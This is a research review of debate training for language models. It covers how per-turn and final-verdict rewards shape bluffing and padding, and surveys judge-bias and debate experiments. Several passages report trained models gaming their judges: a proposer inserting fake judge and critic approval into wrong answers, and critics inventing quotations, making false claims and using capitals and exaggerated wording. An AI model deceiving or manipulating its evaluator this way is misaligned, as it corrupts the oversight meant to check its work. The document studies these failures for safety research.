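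*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a comparison. Its models play a version of Among Us, in which crewmates must identify a hidden imposter and vote them out. Before the discussion and after each message, the game records whom each crewmate would vote for. A crewmate's message earns a reward if it makes the others more certain of the true imposter. Crewmates trained this way won twice as often as those trained with standard reinforcement learning. Sarkar and colleagues thought the standard method's reward for winning was too sparse to teach good discussion.

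This result shows how useful feedback on each message can be, but calculating the reward required knowing who the imposter was. A debate trainer doesn't know the right answer, so the reward would have to follow the judge's belief whether or not it moved towards the truth. The crewmates were also trained separately to draw the right conclusions from messages, which may account for part of the improvement.

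*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) bases the reward for a message on what other players do next, such as how they vote. In the game Werewolf, players on the wolves' side earn it by turning innocent players against one another. This reward covers later effects of a message than a reward for changing beliefs does, but it still isn't a reward for winning the game.

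*One Model, All Roles* (2026) suggests the opposite of the Among Us result. Its model, trained by self-play in multi-turn conversations, did better on every measure of social skill than a model trained with Sotopia-RL's rewards for single utterances. Both started from the same 7-billion-parameter model and talked to the same untrained partner in the test. But the training methods differed in other ways, including Sotopia-RL's use of a separately trained reward model, so the timing of the reward may not explain the better scores.

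A direct test would use the same starting model, judge, questions and computing budget for all debaters, and vary only the reward. It would also need debates in which refutations often change the verdict. Refutations seldom seemed to do so in the debates of Arnesen and colleagues, so the two rewards could produce equally good debaters there even if one of them encouraged bluffing in general. Researchers could then count the openings that contain a persuasive claim the opponent later refutes, and check whether that number grows faster under immediate rewards.

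## Padding and forceful language in trained debaters

A debater can persuade the judge without making a new claim, by repeating a point, writing at greater length, putting words in bold or calling the other side's mistake catastrophic. Text that persuades in this way and adds no relevant information is padding. Opponents can't refute padding the way they can refute a bluff, because it contains no new claim.

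### Why padding pays on every turn

Suppose both sides have run out of arguments in a six-turn debate, and the judge's credence in A is 0.50. Each speaker can be brief, which leaves the credence unchanged, or pad the speech, which shifts the credence 0.05 towards that speaker's side.

| | Both are brief | Only A pads | Both pad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's final credence in A | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
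| Own-turn gains | A 0, B 0 | A 0.15, B 0 | A 0.15, B 0.15 |
| Level payments | A 1.50, B 1.50 | A 1.80, B 1.20 | A 1.65, B 1.50 |
| Net changes | A 0, B 0 | A +0.15, B −0.15 | A 0, B 0 |

With own-turn gains, both debaters earn 0.15 by padding, although the judge finishes where it started. Two more turns would earn each of them another 0.05, so both benefit from a longer debate.

Net change payments remove this shared profit, since two debaters who both pad earn nothing. But a debater that stays brief while its opponent pads loses 0.15, so each still has a reason to pad. A reward equal to the final credence has the same effect.

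Making debaters farsighted doesn't stop them from padding. In the two-turn example, a farsighted A avoided the bluff because it would have lost 0.60 to B's refutation. Padding leads to no comparable loss. B will win back 0.05 by padding its next turn, but B would do that whether or not A had padded, so A pads at any discount factor. B could point out that A is repeating itself, but that uses up part of B's turn and helps only if the judge then gives less weight to the repetition.

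With a win-or-lose verdict, padding helps only when the debate is close. A debater that will finish at 0.80 anyway gains nothing from another 0.05. But if A would finish at 0.47 on the arguments alone, A needs only one more padded turn than B to finish at 0.52 and win.

### Judges that favour length and emphasis

The benefit of padding depends on the judge. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five language models as judges on pairs of answers that a fair judge should call a tie. In one set, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. In another, the two answers had the same content, but one used Markdown, a way of adding headings, lists and bold type. Each score below is the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted answer minus the share for the other.

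| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for the formatted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Formatting might make an answer easier to read, so Soumik had two people judge 30 of the formatted pairs. They preferred Markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five models preferred it 73% to 97% of the time.

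All five models are now fairly old, and newer judges may have other preferences. The differences among the five suggest that choosing the judge carefully would help. But nobody had optimized the answers in this test to exploit the judge, whereas a debater in training gets thousands of chances to discover its own judge's preferences.

People may be susceptible too. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge AI debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical manipulation: greater length, jargon, a logical fallacy or an early framing meant to stick in the reader's mind. Taken together, the manipulations shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. In a balanced debate, that would raise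 the manipulating side's share of the verdicts from 50% to 58.6%.

Greater length had the largest estimated effect, at 11.1 points, but none of the four manipulations had a statistically significant effect on its own. The longer speeches contained an extra supporting reason, so they weren't pure padding. Jargon, which is closer to pure padding, had an estimated effect of 7.2 points.

Live debates might show a smaller effect. Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had already swayed at least one of six AI judges. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged from the original debate, so no opponent pointed out the manipulation.

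### Charging for length

A trainer can penalize debaters for each word they use. Suppose 100 words of padding move the judge by 0.05, and a valid refutation moves the judge by 0.30 but may need 100, 400 or 800 words. The table shows the debater's gain from each passage after subtracting the penalty. A debater does better to leave out any passage with a negative figure.

| Charge per 100 words | Padding, 100 words | Refutation, 100 words | Refutation, 400 words | Refutation, 800 words |
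|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| 0.06 | −0.01 | 0.24 | 0.06 | −0.18 |
| 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.20 | −0.10 | −0.50 |

A penalty of 0.06 stops the padding and leaves the two shorter refutations worthwhile, but it suppresses the 800-word one. Any fixed penalty that stops the padding also suppresses that refutation, because it moves the judge by only 0.0375 per 100 words, less than padding does. A fixed penalty therefore works only if every argument worth hearing persuades the judge more per word than padding does. Refutations of subtle errors are likely to fall short of this, since those errors take longest to explain.

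A length penalty lowers one debater's reward without raising the other's, so the game is no longer strictly zero-sum. The trainer can restore this property by adding the amount deducted from each debater to the opponent's reward, but that also rewards debaters for raising vague objections that take many words to answer.

Another option is to penalize only the words beyond a set allowance. With an allowance of 100 words and a penalty of 0.06 per 100 words after that, the 400-word refutation is worth 0.12 and the 800-word one is worth −0.12. Padding within the allowance is again unpenalized, so a debater with nothing to say will fill it. A debater with a good argument has less reason to pad, because each word of padding takes the place of a word of argument.

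#### Lessons from single models

Single models trained to solve mathematics problems also often write far more reasoning than they need. A common remedy is to give a correct answer a reward of 1 minus a small constant times its length, and a wrong answer 0. According to *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026), simply adding such a length penalty often makes performance worse. One of the two causes it identifies is that the penalty doesn't match the difficulty of the problem.

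*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of shortening a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning. One method, training the model to keep to a fixed token budget, lowered accuracy by only 1.1 percentage points on MATH-500, a fairly easy set of problems, but by 8.8 points on each of two harder sets from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME).

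Their own method sets a target length for each problem, equal to the median length of the model's correct solutions. If a solution exceeds the target, most of the penalty falls on the steps that did least to raise the model's probability of the correct answer. The method halved the average reasoning length and raised average accuracy from 64.2% to 66.8%.

A debate trainer could copy the first part of this method by allowing more words for harder questions. The second part requires the correct answer, which a debate trainer doesn't have. The trainer could instead measure each passage by how far it moved the judge, but then the most effective padding would escape the penalty. Capitals and bold type, for example, would count as useful if they swayed the judge.

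### Rewarding only the verdict

Debaters rewarded only for the final verdict gain nothing from padding whose effects cancel out, so this kind of reward might solve most of the problem. The experiments of Kenton and colleagues test this, because their debaters received no reward for the judge's reactions during the debate.

In the basic version, a proposer solves a mathematics problem, a critic responds, and a judge decides whether the proposer's final answer is correct. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, is a smaller model than the Gemini 2.5 Flash-class debaters. The problems resemble those in the AIME, and the judge solved only 66.7% of the held-out problems by itself. The two sides divide the judge's eight votes between them. Training branches at one random turn per problem, and the debaters learn only from that turn.

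The researchers compared debate with two other kinds of training. In one, the same judge assessed the solution without hearing a critic. In the other, a program checked the final answer against the correct one.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the true answers.

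Without a critic, the proposer learned to pad its solutions with comments that impersonated the judge or an approving critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. In one published example, the problem was to count the orders in which a secretary might type the letters that remain after lunch. The proposer wrongly assumed that the secretary always types the last letter first, and arrived at 128. It then added several paragraphs in which an imaginary critic and judge approved of the answer, with remarks such as "Easy win," and the real judge accepted the answer.

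Adding a critic largely stopped this, but the critic then learned to exploit the judge. In early runs, when Kenton and colleagues set no length limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won almost every debate. They attribute this to the judge's bias towards long answers. They also report, in their summary of the work, that the proposer's accuracy collapsed.

A critic that always wins is harmful because it makes the reward uninformative. Suppose a correct solution normally gets 90% of the judge's votes and a wrong one gets 30%. If padded critiques cut these shares to 10% and 5%, the proposer still does better by being right, but the advantage shrinks from 60 percentage points to 5. With eight votes, chance alone typically shifts a 10% share by about 11 points, so the proposer would need many more debates to learn that correct solutions do better.

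#### Limits of 50 to 150 words

Kenton and colleagues solved this with word limits on every turn except the original solution. They tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, told the debaters about them and deducted reward in proportion to any excess. The critic could still reason privately at any length. All three limits prevented the collapse and led to similar peak accuracy.

The limits didn't stop forceful language. Under a 150-word limit, the critic became more aggressive, used bold type and sometimes dominated the debate, although the proposer's accuracy held steady. Critics also wrote in capitals and insisted that the judge must reject a solution because of a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". The judge had instructions to ignore persuasive language. One version of the prompt described the critic as an "Honest Broker" whose first duty was to the truth, but after training, critics with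 that prompt behaved just like critics whose prompt asked for the strongest case against the solution.

A trainer can remove bold type and capitals with a simple program before the judge reads the speech. Repetition and exaggerated wording are harder to remove, because another model would have to rewrite the speech and might damage the argument.

Some good critiques fit within a short limit. In one problem, the task was to find the smallest value of an expression, and the proposer based its answer on a boundary value that no three positive numbers could reach. In fewer than 100 words, the critic explained that a cubic equation had only one real root at that value, but the solution needed three. The judge checked this and ruled against the proposer.

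Results were similar at all three length limits, which suggests that a decisive critique on these problems seldom needs more than 50 words. Explaining a flaw in a large program or a research plan may take more. Kenton and colleagues worry that limits on the critic could block substantive objections and let subtle errors through. They also think that debate training will probably teach debaters to exploit the judge unless something restricts them.

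#### Why training finds padding so easily

A refutation usually works on one solution, while a long or forceful speech can sway the same judge on any problem, so training can reinforce the same habit in every debate. Kenton and colleagues found some support for this when they trained on only a fifth of their problems. With true answers as the reward, the model did much worse on held-out problems, but the gap between training and held-out problems grew much less when the reward was the judge's verdict. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses vary less from problem to problem than the mathematics does.

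In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues tested the critic's ability to identify correct solutions separately from its ability to persuade the judge. They held the proposer fixed and used the true answers to reward the critic. The critic learned reasonably well when it only had to say whether a solution was correct, but it improved slowly when it had to convince the judge of the correct verdict. They don't know whether the judge was too hard to persuade or its votes were too noisy, but in either case the slow improvement wasn't due to a lack of knowledge on the critic's part.

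Rewarding critics in proportion to the judge's votes may also encourage minor objections. Late in training, critics often complained about ambiguous wording, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. These complaints seldom won a majority, but they sometimes won a few votes. A critic that wins two of the eight votes receives 0.25. Under a majority rule it would receive nothing, which would remove the incentive for such complaints but make the reward signal noisier.

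### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

Kenton and colleagues also ran debates with a weakened judge. They turned off its private reasoning and kept its visible answer under 50 words, so that it had little chance of solving the problems itself. They then compared a solution alone, with a critique, and with both a critique and a rebuttal.

The judge's verdicts matched the truth more closely with each added turn, from the solution alone to the critique to the rebuttal, and the proposer's accuracy also rose with each turn. With a rebuttal, accuracy came close to what the normal judge had achieved with only a critique. Preliminary runs with the normal judge had shown no benefit from rebuttals.

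With no rebuttal to face, critics mainly bluffed. They invented quotations from the solution or falsely said that the proposer had misread the problem, and they added bold type and capitals. This easily swayed the judge, even though it had the solution and could have checked the quotations.

Critics behaved in much the same way when the proposer could reply. The rebuttals had a worse tone than the critiques, with capitals, bold type and accusations against the critic. But the judge focused more on the mathematics with rebuttals than without them.

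A possible explanation is that a rebuttal gives even a weak judge a reason to check the disputed step. An invented quotation is a specific false claim, so the proposer can point out that the solution doesn't contain those words. The capitals may add nothing to this, or may even interfere with it. The experiment can't separate the effect of rebuttals from the effect of emphasis, because no version allowed rebuttals but removed the emphasis.

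Some critiques contained no definite claim. In one debate, the proposer correctly solved an equation involving powers. The critic urged the judge to look carefully at the calculation of a derivative but didn't say that anything was wrong. The rebuttal called the critique "baseless" and repeated that the derivative was correct, and the judge agreed. Without a rebuttal, the critic would have cast doubt on a correct step at no risk, because its speech contained nothing false to expose.

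Kenton and colleagues aren't very worried about a critic that misleads. They compare it to a defence attorney who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts. After training, the developer keeps only the proposer's first answer and discards the rest of the debate, so only that answer needs to be right. But they say their critics fell short of this ideal because the critics put so much effort into superficial attempts to sway the judge.

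This defence depends on the model using the critic's tricks only when it plays the critic. The same network plays both sides, and nobody has tested whether a model that learns to invent quotations as a critic becomes more likely to do so elsewhere.

### Harsh critiques of correct solutions

Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment, also published in 2026. In their four-turn debates, the critic learned to agree with the proposal at first and attack it in the last speech. Kenton and colleagues describe the work as concurrent with their own.

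The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the problems came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems. The judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B in one set of runs and the debaters' own starting model in another. Reward again depended only on the final verdict. The researchers trained on two-turn and four-turn debates, which they compared with a proposer whose solutions went straight to the judge and with training on the true answers.

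The proposer became more accurate in every run. With the weaker judge, both kinds of debate led to higher accuracy than the judge alone did, but lower accuracy than the true answers did. With the stronger judge, the four methods gave similar results, probably because that judge could already tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly.

The critics learned to attack every proposal in strong, emotive language, whether it was right or wrong. They called solutions incomplete and repeatedly said that these did not meet the standard of a proof. In the four-turn debates with the weaker judge, verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mostly because the judge rejected correct solutions. The stronger judge's verdicts worsened in the same way, but more slowly and less severely.

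Speeches already had a cap of 768 tokens, which is several hundred words and far more than Kenton and colleagues allowed. Critics didn't need more length than this to overwhelm the judge. The complaint that a solution is "incomplete" also gives the proposer little to refute, since almost any solution could include more detail.

Accuracy kept rising here even as the judge rejected more correct solutions, whereas it collapsed in Kenton and colleagues' unrestricted runs. Wells and colleagues suggest that a proposer still has an incentive to write the best solution it can, even when rejection is likely. This incentive lasts as long as the judge accepts correct solutions more often than incorrect ones. The problems here were also easier. Kenton and colleagues point out that the starting model could already solve most of them, and think the researchers restricted its reasoning to leave room for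 improvement.

The results come from a single random seed, and the researchers regard them as illustrative. They attribute the results to the structure of the game, in which the critic speaks last and earns reward only when the judge rejects the proposal. They suggest either having both sides write their final statements simultaneously or giving the critic a large penalty when the proposer shows that a critique is spurious. The second change resembles Demski's penalty for being refuted and could silence an honest critic in the same way.

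*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reviews both experiments and describes preventing debaters from exploiting the judge as an open challenge.

### How much more padding would per-turn rewards cause?

In both experiments, critics used forceful language because it won debates, even though they received no per-turn reward. Rewarding the critic in a two-turn debate for the judge's immediate reaction would have made no difference, because the critic speaks last and the judge's reaction to its speech is the verdict.

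It would have affected the proposer, because a level reward for the opening would depend on the judge's view of the solution before the critique, which is almost exactly the reward in the runs without a critic. Those runs produced the impersonations and the lower peak accuracy, which is some indirect evidence against rewarding an opening this way. The comparison isn't exact, because the judge's instructions differed slightly and the model in those runs was never trained as a critic.

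Per-turn and final-verdict rewards should differ most in the middle of longer debates, where rewarding a debater for the gains from its own turn encourages padding even if the opponent later cancels those gains. Neither experiment used per-turn rewards there. Their debaters already padded or used forceful language under a final-verdict reward, so the experiments can't show how much more of it per-turn rewards would add.
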